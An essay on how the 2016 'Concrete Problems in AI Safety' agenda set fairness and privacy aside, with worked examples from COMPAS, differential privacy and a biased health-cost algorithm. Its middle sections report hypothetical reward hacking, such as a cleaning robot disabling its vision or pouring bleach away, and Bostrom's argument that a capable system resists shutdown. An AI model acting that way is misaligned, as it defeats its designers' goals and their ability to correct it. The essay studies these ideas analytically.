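# Fairness and privacy in early machine learning safety agendas

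## What were safety, fairness and privacy research in machine learning in 2016?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. By 2016 lenders, employers and courts were using statistical predictions in decisions about people, and the researchers who worried about the consequences worked in largely separate communities. Fairness researchers studied unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. Privacy researchers studied what can be learned about people from a dataset that includes them, or from a model trained on it. Read literally, "AI safety" means research on preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems, which would seem to include fairness and privacy, but public discussion mostly used the phrase more narrowly.

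Research agendas, which set out the problems a field should work on and how to frame them, show how narrowly some researchers defined machine learning safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named fairness and privacy as related problems but limited its own list to accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design of a machine learning system. A 2021 successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set the two subjects aside in nearly the same words. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, have disputed that choice ever since. Judging it requires knowing what each community was doing at the time.

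### Fairness

In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised a one-day workshop for fairness researchers, soon known as FAT/ML, at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in Montreal. In NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers presented it as a response to a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year. The review had warned that decisions based on large datasets could discriminate unintentionally, and had called for technical expertise to prevent this. The workshop's questions included which formal properties make a classifier fair, and how a classifier can stay accurate without discriminatory biases. The subject was young, and one participant recalled in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that when she left a job in 2011 to study such questions, she knew of nobody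 else working on them. Further workshops followed in Lille in July 2015 and New York in November 2016, and the first FAT* Conference, in February 2018, grew out of this series and several like it.

The field's standard example is a May 2016 analysis of COMPAS by the American newsroom ProPublica. COMPAS is a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Four ProPublica reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where the authorities used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched the scores to public criminal records and looked for new arrests over the following two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted any score above 4 as higher-risk.

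| Two-year follow-up, from ProPublica's counts | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among all defendants | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

(The first row is arithmetic on the counts; ProPublica printed the other three.)

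Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Yet among defendants with that label, about the same share of each group was rearrested. ProPublica gave more weight to the difference in errors and concluded that the score was biased. Criminal Justice Datasheets, a catalogue of crime data, notes that later research challenged this conclusion. All four rows also use new arrests, which are only a proxy for new crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, the outcome data already reflect that difference.

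Formal criteria make it possible to say which row one cares about. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, wrote Ŷ for the prediction, Y for what actually happened and A for membership of a protected group, each taking the value 0 or 1. The older criterion, demographic parity, requires

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1}.

In words, the system must give the label to the same share of each group. COMPAS fails this in the first row of the table, 59 per cent against 35. The criterion that Hardt and his co-authors proposed, equalised odds, requires

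Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y}, for y = 0 and for y = 1.

This criterion compares people who had the same outcome. Among those who did not reoffend, each group must be equally likely to get a higher-risk label, and the same must be true among those who did reoffend. COMPAS fails this criterion too, as the second and third rows show.

Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and accepting unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when training data on one group are scarce. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever outcomes differ between groups. In Broward County, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest, so even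 a perfect predictor would have violated demographic parity. Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor, but a score whose risk estimates are accurate within each group will in general fail it.

Hardt and colleagues showed that engineers could equalize error rates across groups by taking an already trained score and choosing a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes with an element of chance. Hiding race from the system does not work, since other features usually encode it. They also acknowledged a limit of their method, which they illustrated with two situations that have identical statistics. In one, the best score draws on race directly. In the other, it draws on something like wealth, which differs between the groups and itself predicts repayment. Most people would judge the two situations differently, but no test that uses only predictions, groups and outcomes can distinguish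 them.

### Privacy

People in a dataset can still be identified after their names are deleted. Suppose a hospital publishes patient records that show postcode, date of birth and sex. Anyone with a list that has those three columns and names, such as a voter roll, can match the two and put names back on many of the records, which is called re-identification. One defence, k-anonymity, coarsens or deletes identifying columns until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. It works poorly on detailed data, where almost any combination of columns may single somebody out. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) considered it almost entirely inapplicable to large, varied datasets. Trained models can also leak private information. The paper cites an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system just by sending it queries.

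Differential privacy gives up on disguising records and limits how much any one record can affect what comes out. An algorithm M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in a single entry, and for every set S of possible outputs. Take D as the data with your record in it and D′ as the same data without it. M has to involve chance, usually through added noise, so each dataset yields a spread of possible outputs. The left side is the probability that the output lands in S when your record is there; the right side caps it by reference to the probability when your record is missing.

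The number ε, often called the privacy budget, sets the cap. At ε = 0, leaving δ aside, the two probabilities must be equal, so no one can learn anything from the output about whether you took part. At ε = 0.1, they may differ by a factor of up to about 1.1. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the cap fails, and should be less than one divided by the number of records. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped.

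The guarantee holds whatever else an adversary knows, so having a voter roll does not help them break it. Someone can still learn about you from patterns that would appear in other people's data without yours.

Abadi and colleagues applied differential privacy to neural networks. Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on the examples. At each step, their algorithm computes a separate adjustment for each example, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length, averages them and adds random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with δ at 0.00001, the network reached 90 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.5, 95 per cent at ε = 2 and 97 per cent at ε = 8, the last about 1.3 points below a network without privacy protection. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, accuracy at ε = 8 was 73 per cent, against roughly 80 without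 protection. The paper describes these privacy budgets as modest, but e^8 is nearly 3,000, so the worst-case guarantee at ε = 8, where accuracy was highest, is rather loose.

Six of the privacy paper's seven authors worked at Google, and the seventh, Ian Goodfellow, did his part of the work there before moving to OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané) belonged to Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. Amodei and colleagues cited the privacy paper while it was still in press and thanked Goodfellow for his comments and discussions. They did not leave privacy off their list for lack of contact with the people working on it.

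### Safety

Many terms in the safety debate of these years came from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that surpass human abilities. The core worry is that designers may be unable to correct their mistake if they specify a task badly and the system is more capable than they are. Even without malice, a system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. It has a similar reason to gather resources.

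Many machine learning researchers found this remote. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn (2016) brought up the comparison in *Transcript*, a podcast with Amodei, in order to disagree with it. Amodei's position was somewhere in between. He called Bostrom's writing thought-provoking and was glad that somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems. He described the disagreement as tactical.

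*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, was an earlier attempt to address near and distant concerns together. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey then worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Their document accompanied an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. It divides research into short-term and long-term priorities, and defends the long-term part by analogy with home insurance, which is worth a modest outlay as long as the chance of fire is not negligible.

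The short-term half has three parts, which cover the economy, law and ethics, and computer science for robust AI. The computer science part is divided into verification, validity, security and control. Validity concerns systems that meet their formal requirements but still behave badly, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for collecting dirt, so it dumps its load and collects it again.

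Privacy appears in the part on law and ethics, after liability for autonomous vehicles, machine ethics and autonomous weapons. The entry is about how AI systems that interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy. So the document treats privacy mainly as a question for lawyers and policymakers, although the entry also cites a technical paper from 2000 on privacy-preserving data mining, which Abadi and colleagues cite as early work in their own field.

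Russell and colleagues include no entry on discrimination. The closest they come is a remark, under labour market forecasting, that inequality from automation "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". This remark is about who loses income to machines, not about machines that score people unfairly. Unfair scoring was the subject of the FAT/ML workshop, held weeks before the 2015 conference where Russell and colleagues gathered input for their draft.

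The long-term half keeps verification, validity, security and control but omits the parts on economics and on law and ethics, so it no longer covers privacy. The text contains no argument that privacy will matter less once systems are more capable.

### The White House workshops

Public workshops on AI brought these concerns together in the summer of 2016. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* lists the four that the White House science office announced: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic implications in New York on 7 July. By September the White House (2016) counted five events and 161 responses to its call for public comment.

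The programme held separate meetings on safety and social questions, in different cities. The New York meeting focused on the next five to ten years, and its themes were social inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics, according to Silicon Valley Robotics, an industry group.

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four workshops. Many speakers insisted that discussion should stick to short-term issues, then talked about control, transparency and bias when they described their own research. Conn thought all of these mattered for advanced systems too, and did not understand why people separated short-term issues from long-term ones. Her institute promotes work on long-term risk, so she had a stake in that view. But she counted bias among the problems common to both horizons, even though the priorities that her institute's president had helped write did not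 include it under either.

In the same podcast, at the end of August, Amodei described the divisions more mildly. He said that researchers differed over which social impacts deserved most attention, and that he and some of his colleagues were very interested in fairness. He had met nobody who thought that unfair treatment by AI systems was not worth preventing. He also did not much mind if a large part of the field left social impacts to others, since research depends on specialisation, as long as enough people worked on them.

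## What did the 2016 paper say about fairness and privacy, and why did it set them aside?

Amodei and colleagues mentioned fairness and privacy in two short passages, one in the introduction and one just before the conclusion. Nearly everything in between is about accidents, so their definition of an accident determines what their agenda covers.

### Accidents and the cleaning robot

The paper defines accidents three times. The abstract has the shortest version, which traces them to poor design. The introduction lists what counts as poor design: specifying the wrong objective function, being careless about the learning process, or making another machine learning implementation error. (An objective function is the formula that scores how well a system is doing, and training adjusts the system to improve its score.) In the fullest version, in the second section, an accident occurs when a designer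 had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the deployed system failed to achieve it in a way that led to harm. The standard for judging the system is therefore the designer's intention. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm and no condition about who suffers it.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) sorted safety problems by where the design went wrong, and illustrated each with a fictional office-cleaning robot. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues later sorted problems by what engineers can do about a hazard, such as withstanding or identifying it.

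Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective. If a robot earns points only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the vase doesn't affect the score. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a negative side effect. Designers could penalise broken vases, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. A more general idea is to penalise any change to the room, measured as the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between its present and initial states. However, a robot with that penalty would also try to stop other people from changing the room. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still, although standing still can be harmful too, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

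Reward hacking also starts from a wrong objective, but here the system finds a loophole. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can disable its vision or cover the mess up. The loophole often exists because the designer rewarded a proxy for the goal. For example, a robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

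In other cases the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but people would not want a robot that interrupted them so often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called this problem scalable oversight. It suggested showing the robot its true score on only a small fraction of attempts and having it learn which easier-to-check signals, such as visible dirt, predict that score.

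A system with the right objective can still do harm while it is learning, or because it learned from the wrong data. Safe exploration means letting a cleaning robot experiment with mopping strategies without letting it put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift concerns a robot that learned to clean on factory floors and now works in an office, where its usual cleaning materials may do damage and it may try to wash a pet with soap.

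For each of its five problems, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that a small team could start at once. For side effects, it proposed a toy world full of vases, with a new obstacle course in every round, to test whether an agent can learn to avoid breaking things without being told to. For oversight, it proposed hiding the reward in all but a random 10 per cent of rounds and measuring how much more slowly the agent learns.

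The robot in the paper's examples never chooses between people or reveals information about them. The harm is to furniture, belongings, pets and the robot itself. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions other systems, including advertising, power grids and medical diagnosis, but a reader who knows the agenda through the robot examples would have little reason to think of a loan applicant or a hospital patient.

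### The two passages on fairness and privacy

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" opens with recent successes in machine learning and the worries that came with them, including the privacy, security, fairness, economic and military implications of autonomous systems. The next paragraph says, "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", a statement that both critics and defenders of the paper rely on. But the same sentence goes on to say that the paper will discuss "another class of problem", accidents, which it describes as also relevant to AI's effects on society.

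The second passage is in a section on related efforts. The section first covers engineers who verify physical systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, then a "futurist community" concerned with superintelligence, then earlier calls for safety work, including the 2015 priorities of Russell and colleagues. It ends with an entry headed "Related Problems in Safety", which lists six questions, each followed by references.

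| Item | Question, in paraphrase | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How can we protect privacy when systems learn from sensitive data such as medical data? | Two, both on differential privacy: a 2014 survey and the paper by Abadi and colleagues |
| Fairness | How can we make sure that systems do not discriminate? | Six, on discrimination in data mining, prediction and hiring, and on training fair classifiers |
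| Security | What can a malicious adversary do to a system? | Six, on fooling trained models and on corrupting what they learn from |
| Abuse | How do we prevent people from using systems to attack or harm others? | One, an open letter on autonomous weapons |
| Transparency | How can we understand what complicated systems are doing? | Four, on visualising what neural networks have learned |
| Policy | How do we predict and respond to economic and social consequences? | Four, three on automation and work and one on robotics law |

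A footnote in the paper distinguishes security problems, such as a criminal trying to fool a face recognition system, from abuse of machine learning, such as a criminal training a system to break into websites.

Unlike the 2015 priorities, the 2016 paper's list had an entry on discrimination and treated privacy as an engineering problem rather than a legal one. Treating privacy this way also narrowed the subject, because differential privacy protects people whose records are in a dataset, but not people recognised by a surveillance camera in the street.

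The fairness references are mostly technical too, though one, *Hiring by Algorithm*, is about employers who use predictions to choose staff. The six do not include ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, published the month before.

The list included some of the authors' own research, so a place on it did not mean they thought a subject unimportant. Olah had written or co-written two of the four works cited under transparency, and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six authors, had co-written one of those cited under security. But none of the six had written or co-written any of the works cited under fairness or privacy.

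"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" closed its list by calling research on these topics urgent and promising and predicting "fruitful intersection" with its own. It did not say where the intersection lay, but its section on reward hacking suggests one example. That section proposed "adversarial blinding", which means training a model so that it cannot carry information about a chosen variable, to keep an agent from working out how its reward is generated. A lender could use the same technique to stop a model from reconstructing an applicant's race from other details, which deleting the race column would not prevent.

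"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists fairness under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", which is hard to reconcile with how the paper uses the word "safety" elsewhere. Its introduction says that public discussions often refer to reducing accident risk as "AI safety". If safety means preventing accidents, and fairness belongs to a different class of problem, then fairness is not a safety problem. Yet the paper also says that many topics on the list "are closely related to or overlap with the issue of accidents". The heading could mean problems that are related to safety, or problems within safety that are related to accidents. The text under it fits either reading, so both sides of the later dispute can quote the paper.

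Two months later, Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, interviewed Amodei for Conn's podcast. When Amodei listed risks worth preventing, he named systems that do things "we didn't intend" separately from systems that treat people unfairly. He also listed economic harm and internet security.

### Photo captions, risk scores and accents

The paper gave several reasons for expecting accidents to matter more in future. Researchers were making progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. Agents and their environments were becoming more complex. Systems were also gaining autonomy, and the paper's reasoning on this point bears directly on fairness. According to the paper, systems that only give a recommendation to a human user, "such as photo captioning apps", typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm",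 while machines that control an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

COMPAS and programs that rank job applicants for a manager only give recommendations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" hedged its claim that such systems have limited potential for harm with "typically" and "relatively". Its reasoning is sound for bizarre outputs, because a person who reviews the output before acting on it can catch the mistake. Human review is much weaker protection against skewed outputs, because it checks one case at a time. A judge who sees a single score cannot tell that mistaken higher-risk labels go more often to black defendants. That pattern appears only when somebody collects many cases and compares them, as ProPublica's reporters did.

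The paper's section on distributional shift gives an example of a recommender that does harm, a classifier so confident in a wrong medical diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection.

Photo captioning was an odd choice of harmless example for a group led from Google, whose photo service had labelled black people as gorillas the year before. Amodei brought this up himself in the podcast, called it "incredibly offensive", and said it had reinforced his interest in unpredictable failures. He later used it to explain distributional shift. He said the app had been trained mostly on pictures of white people, and also on pictures of monkeys, but never on pictures of people with a different skin colour. The last claim may well be a simplification, as he was speaking off the cuff and gave no figures. He said the app should have recognised that the picture was unlike anything in its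 training data and been careful about which label to apply.

This technical diagnosis is reasonable, and it leads to a software remedy in which the system detects unfamiliar inputs. Someone focused on fairness would also ask why black faces were unfamiliar to the system, and whether the developers had measured errors for each group before release.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats accents in a similar way. It calls the distribution of the training data p₀ and the distribution that the system meets in use p\*. The system should often perform well on p\* and detect when it is performing badly. One approach assumes that the relation between an input x and its correct answer y stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), and only the mix of inputs changes. Engineers can then give each training example the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose recordings of accented speech make up 2 per cent of a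 training set but 20 per cent of what users say. If the accented recordings are otherwise representative, each gets a weight of 10, and the system learns as if they had been more common. The paper warns that when the training set contains hardly any such recordings, the weights become very large and the estimates unreliable.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in which a speech recogniser would be trained on a standard dataset and tested on noisy and accented speech, with the goal of "well-calibrated results (if not necessarily good results)". A well-calibrated system is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, so a recogniser could pass this test while failing most accented speakers, provided it had low confidence in those transcriptions. A system that can flag its likely errors is useful because it can ask the speaker to repeat or call a human, but people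 with accents still get worse service.

The proposal lists noise and accent together as ways a recording can differ from the training set. Its advantage over most fairness criteria is that nobody needs to decide in advance which groups deserve protection, or to record who belongs to them. But it catches unequal treatment only when the data shift between training and use. If accented speakers make up the same 20 per cent in both, p₀ and p\* match, and a system can still do worse on their speech because the other 80 per cent counts for more in its overall accuracy. The paper's two requirements also concern p\* as a whole, and don't cover how errors are divided among the people in it.

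"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats offensive text similarly. The same section describes a language model that produces such text while "confident" that it is unproblematic, and attributes the error to unfamiliar inputs. It does not discuss whom the text offends.

### The reasons the authors gave

Amodei and colleagues explained why they chose to focus on accidents, but they never gave a specific reason for leaving out fairness or privacy. Readers have to work out whether the reasons for choosing accidents also explain the omission.

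The most relevant reason is scope. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with one class of problem and described a thorough overview of related topics as beyond its scope. Amodei's remarks on specialisation in the podcast are consistent with this. He also said that the project began when he looked for research on the failures that worried him and found it scattered over parts of the literature that had little contact with one another. The work was often tied to particular applications and written before the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted a single document that reviewed it and said what to do next. Fairness researchers already had workshops, and privacy researchers had a common definition to build on, so both groups had less need for such a document. However, Amodei did not make this comparison himself, and the inclusion of safe exploration counts against it, because the paper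 called that problem arguably the most studied of its five.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also favored problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. Amodei placed great weight on what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects a fault, tests for it, finds the suspicion partly right, and tries again. This criterion explains why the agenda differs from Bostrom's book, but not why it omits privacy or fairness, since Abadi and colleagues had already run experiments on privacy and ProPublica had measured fairness.

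The wish to avoid speculation does not explain why the paper set fairness aside either. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper on Google's research blog, complained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Discrimination by a risk score that courts were already using was a documented harm in 2016, so an agenda meant to start from such harms would have put fairness near the top of its list.

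Olah also described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes a similar point about reward hacking. In existing advertising systems, a broken feedback loop costs only some temporary revenue, but the problem may become more severe as agents grow more complex and act over longer periods. The agenda therefore covered problems that researchers could test on existing systems but that mattered chiefly for later ones. Fairness and privacy were not minor issues in 2016, and many of their problems are both testable and harmful now, which may be why they did not fit the agenda. This is an inference from Olah's description of the five problems, since his post does not mention fairness or privacy.

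OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a companion post by Greg Brockman and Paul Christiano, another of the paper's authors, does not mention fairness or privacy either. It describes preventing accidents as making sure that systems do "what people actually want them to do", which is broader than the designer's objective because it includes what other people want. It then covers the same five areas. Neither announcement includes the paper's sentence of support or its list of six.

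The other evidence about motive is circumstantial, and much of it suggests that the authors chose problems for their bearing on very capable future systems. Two of them had already written informally about AI safety, and the paper credits those writings with inspiring parts of it. Amodei told Baum that he saw many of the dangers that worried Bostrom as side effects and reward hacking in a system more powerful than humans. The Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work with a grant. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, wrote in a June 2016 post that four of the authors were its friends and technical advisers. In the same post, he recommended the paper as a guide to the research on risks from advanced AI that the organisation would be most excited to fund.

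None of this establishes why the authors set fairness and privacy aside. Karnofsky was describing what a funder liked about the paper. The authors said they expected their work to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks, and there is no reason to think they were insincere.

The authors may also have wanted to win over sceptical colleagues. Amodei was pleased that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised the paper, and he thought its concreteness explained much of the good reception. A short list of engineering problems probably did help, but fairness and privacy were respectable subjects with their own mathematical definitions, and adding them would hardly have put Etzioni off. A simpler guess is that the authors wrote about what they knew. Amodei had worked on speech, vision and language, and by his own account had recently become interested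 in reinforcement learning. Later writers have offered broader explanations that draw on evidence from after 2016.

### A wider definition from the same year

Amodei and colleagues could have used a definition of safety that includes discrimination. Kush Varshney of IBM had proposed one five months before their paper appeared, in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He borrowed it from safety engineering, which deals with bridges and chemical plants. Amodei and colleagues did not cite him.

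His definition of safety depends on outcomes, not on what the designer intended. Every unwanted outcome has a cost to people, and it counts as a harm only if that cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain. Safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes.

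Varshney argued that standard machine learning falls short of this in two ways. It minimises an average error, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where h is the model, X the information about a case, Y the true answer and L a penalty for getting it wrong. The average covers only data like the training data, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether real cases will be similar. The penalty also depends only on the prediction and the answer, although how much a mistake harms someone may also depend on who they are. Varshney therefore let the penalty depend on X as well.

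Varshney then divided applications into two types. In medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, predictions can profoundly affect people's lives, so safety is paramount. In video streaming or choosing a news story for a web portal, mistakes do little harm and safety hardly matters. Because Varshney ranked systems by what is at stake for the person, a sentencing score comes at the top. It falls near the harmless end of the ranking by Amodei and colleagues, which is based on autonomy.

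Fairness comes in as a kind of safety factor. Engineers design a beam to carry more than its expected load, and the ratio between the two is the safety factor. Varshney proposed a similar ratio between groups. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, developed the idea in a longer paper, posted that October and revised in 2017, which limits the ratio to

R_p / R_u ≤ 5/4,

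where R_p stands for the risk of harm to protected groups and R_u for the risk to everyone else. The figure comes from the four-fifths rule, a benchmark in the study of discrimination. (Varshney's first version had set a minimum of 4/5 for the same ratio. Taken literally, that would require the protected group to suffer at least a certain amount of harm, which he cannot have meant.)

The longer paper's formula still needs a correction, because it adds up the expected harm over each group without dividing by the group's size. Suppose a protected group makes up 10 per cent of applicants and each member faces four times the harm that others face. The formula gives (0.1 × 4)/(0.9 × 1), or about 0.44, well below the limit. Dividing each group's total by its size gives a ratio of 4, far above the limit. The surrounding text refers to the risk to members of each group, so the second calculation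 is surely the intended one.

Varshney and Alemzadeh applied the idea to a real case, a model for approving solar panel loans to poor people in rural India. The application form included a surname, which in that region is a strong sign of religion and caste. Using it made the predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but the decisions less fair. A lender who cared only about repayment would keep the surname. Varshney and Alemzadeh took society's perspective and regarded unfairness as the real harm. They noted that dropping the surname would not be enough and recommended a safety margin on accuracy for each group instead.

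Varshney gives privacy much less attention. In his conclusion, he calls the risk of disclosing personal information through published records "a safety issue". He says it concerns the wider system around a model rather than the model's predictions, and leaves it for future work.

Even this wider definition leaves out some discrimination, because a harm must exceed a threshold to count. Varshney and Alemzadeh considered an advertising system that shows somebody a lower-paying job when it could have shown a better one. The person might end up with a lower quality of life, but they regarded this as too delayed and hypothetical to be a safety issue. They could have argued otherwise, because their definition assigns costs to sets of events as well as to single ones. A small loss repeated across millions of job seekers might well exceed the threshold, but they did not calculate the total.

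## Do unfair or privacy-breaching systems count as accidents under the paper's own definition?

To test a case against the 2016 paper's definition of an accident, one has to ask what the system was for, whether it harmed anyone, whether the designer expected the harm, and whether poor design caused it. A hospital's software can meet these conditions as easily as a cleaning robot can. (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, two critics of the paper, later carried out a similar exercise with case studies of their own.)

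Amodei and colleagues read a designer's objective broadly, so a system may fail at fairness or privacy even if the designer never stated them as goals. In discussing side effects, they wrote that a designer who formalises "perform task X" should really have added "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. On this reading, a designer who forgets about some of the people a system affects has made a mistake in the objective, but it is less clear whether harm to them counts as an accident if the designer considered them and didn't care.

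### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they use software to choose candidates. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outside auditors, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015.

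The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

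The algorithm nonetheless predicted costs well. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score corresponded to similar costs in both groups. The problem was that costs reflected the care patients received rather than the care they needed. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discussed possible causes, including transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of black patients.

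To measure the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

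The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a clear example of a wrong objective, which Amodei and colleagues described as leading to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Obermeyer and colleagues also concluded that the objective was at fault. Black patients generate lower costs at the same level of illness, so an accurate prediction of costs has to be biased as a prediction of health, and more data would not have helped. The case resembles the robot that earns points for using bleach, except that the algorithm did not exploit a loophole; the proxy was already wrong for black patients when the designer chose it.

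The harm also appears to have been unexpected. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The manufacturer's help in reducing the bias suggests that it had not wanted the original result.

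Whether the definition applies depends on the designer's objective. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money. If savings had been the only goal, the algorithm would have done what its designers wanted, and the definition would not apply. But the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and it failed to do that.

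The study also tests the paper's claim that systems which only make recommendations typically have limited potential to cause harm. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been drawn at random within each band of risk scores, and 26.9 per cent if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been chosen. So the doctors corrected, at most, a small part of the bias.

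The designers could have found the mistake before release by comparing scores with diagnoses, which does not require millions of patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study, examined the same case with a tool called AEquity and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them black, was enough to identify which of the three outcomes would introduce the least bias. The design can fairly be called poor, but standard practice in the industry was equally poor, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

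### Face analysis and unfamiliar faces

Amodei had explained Google's offensive photo labels as a result of distributional shift, and *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found a similar pattern in other companies' products. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final judgment of each person's skin type.

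| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

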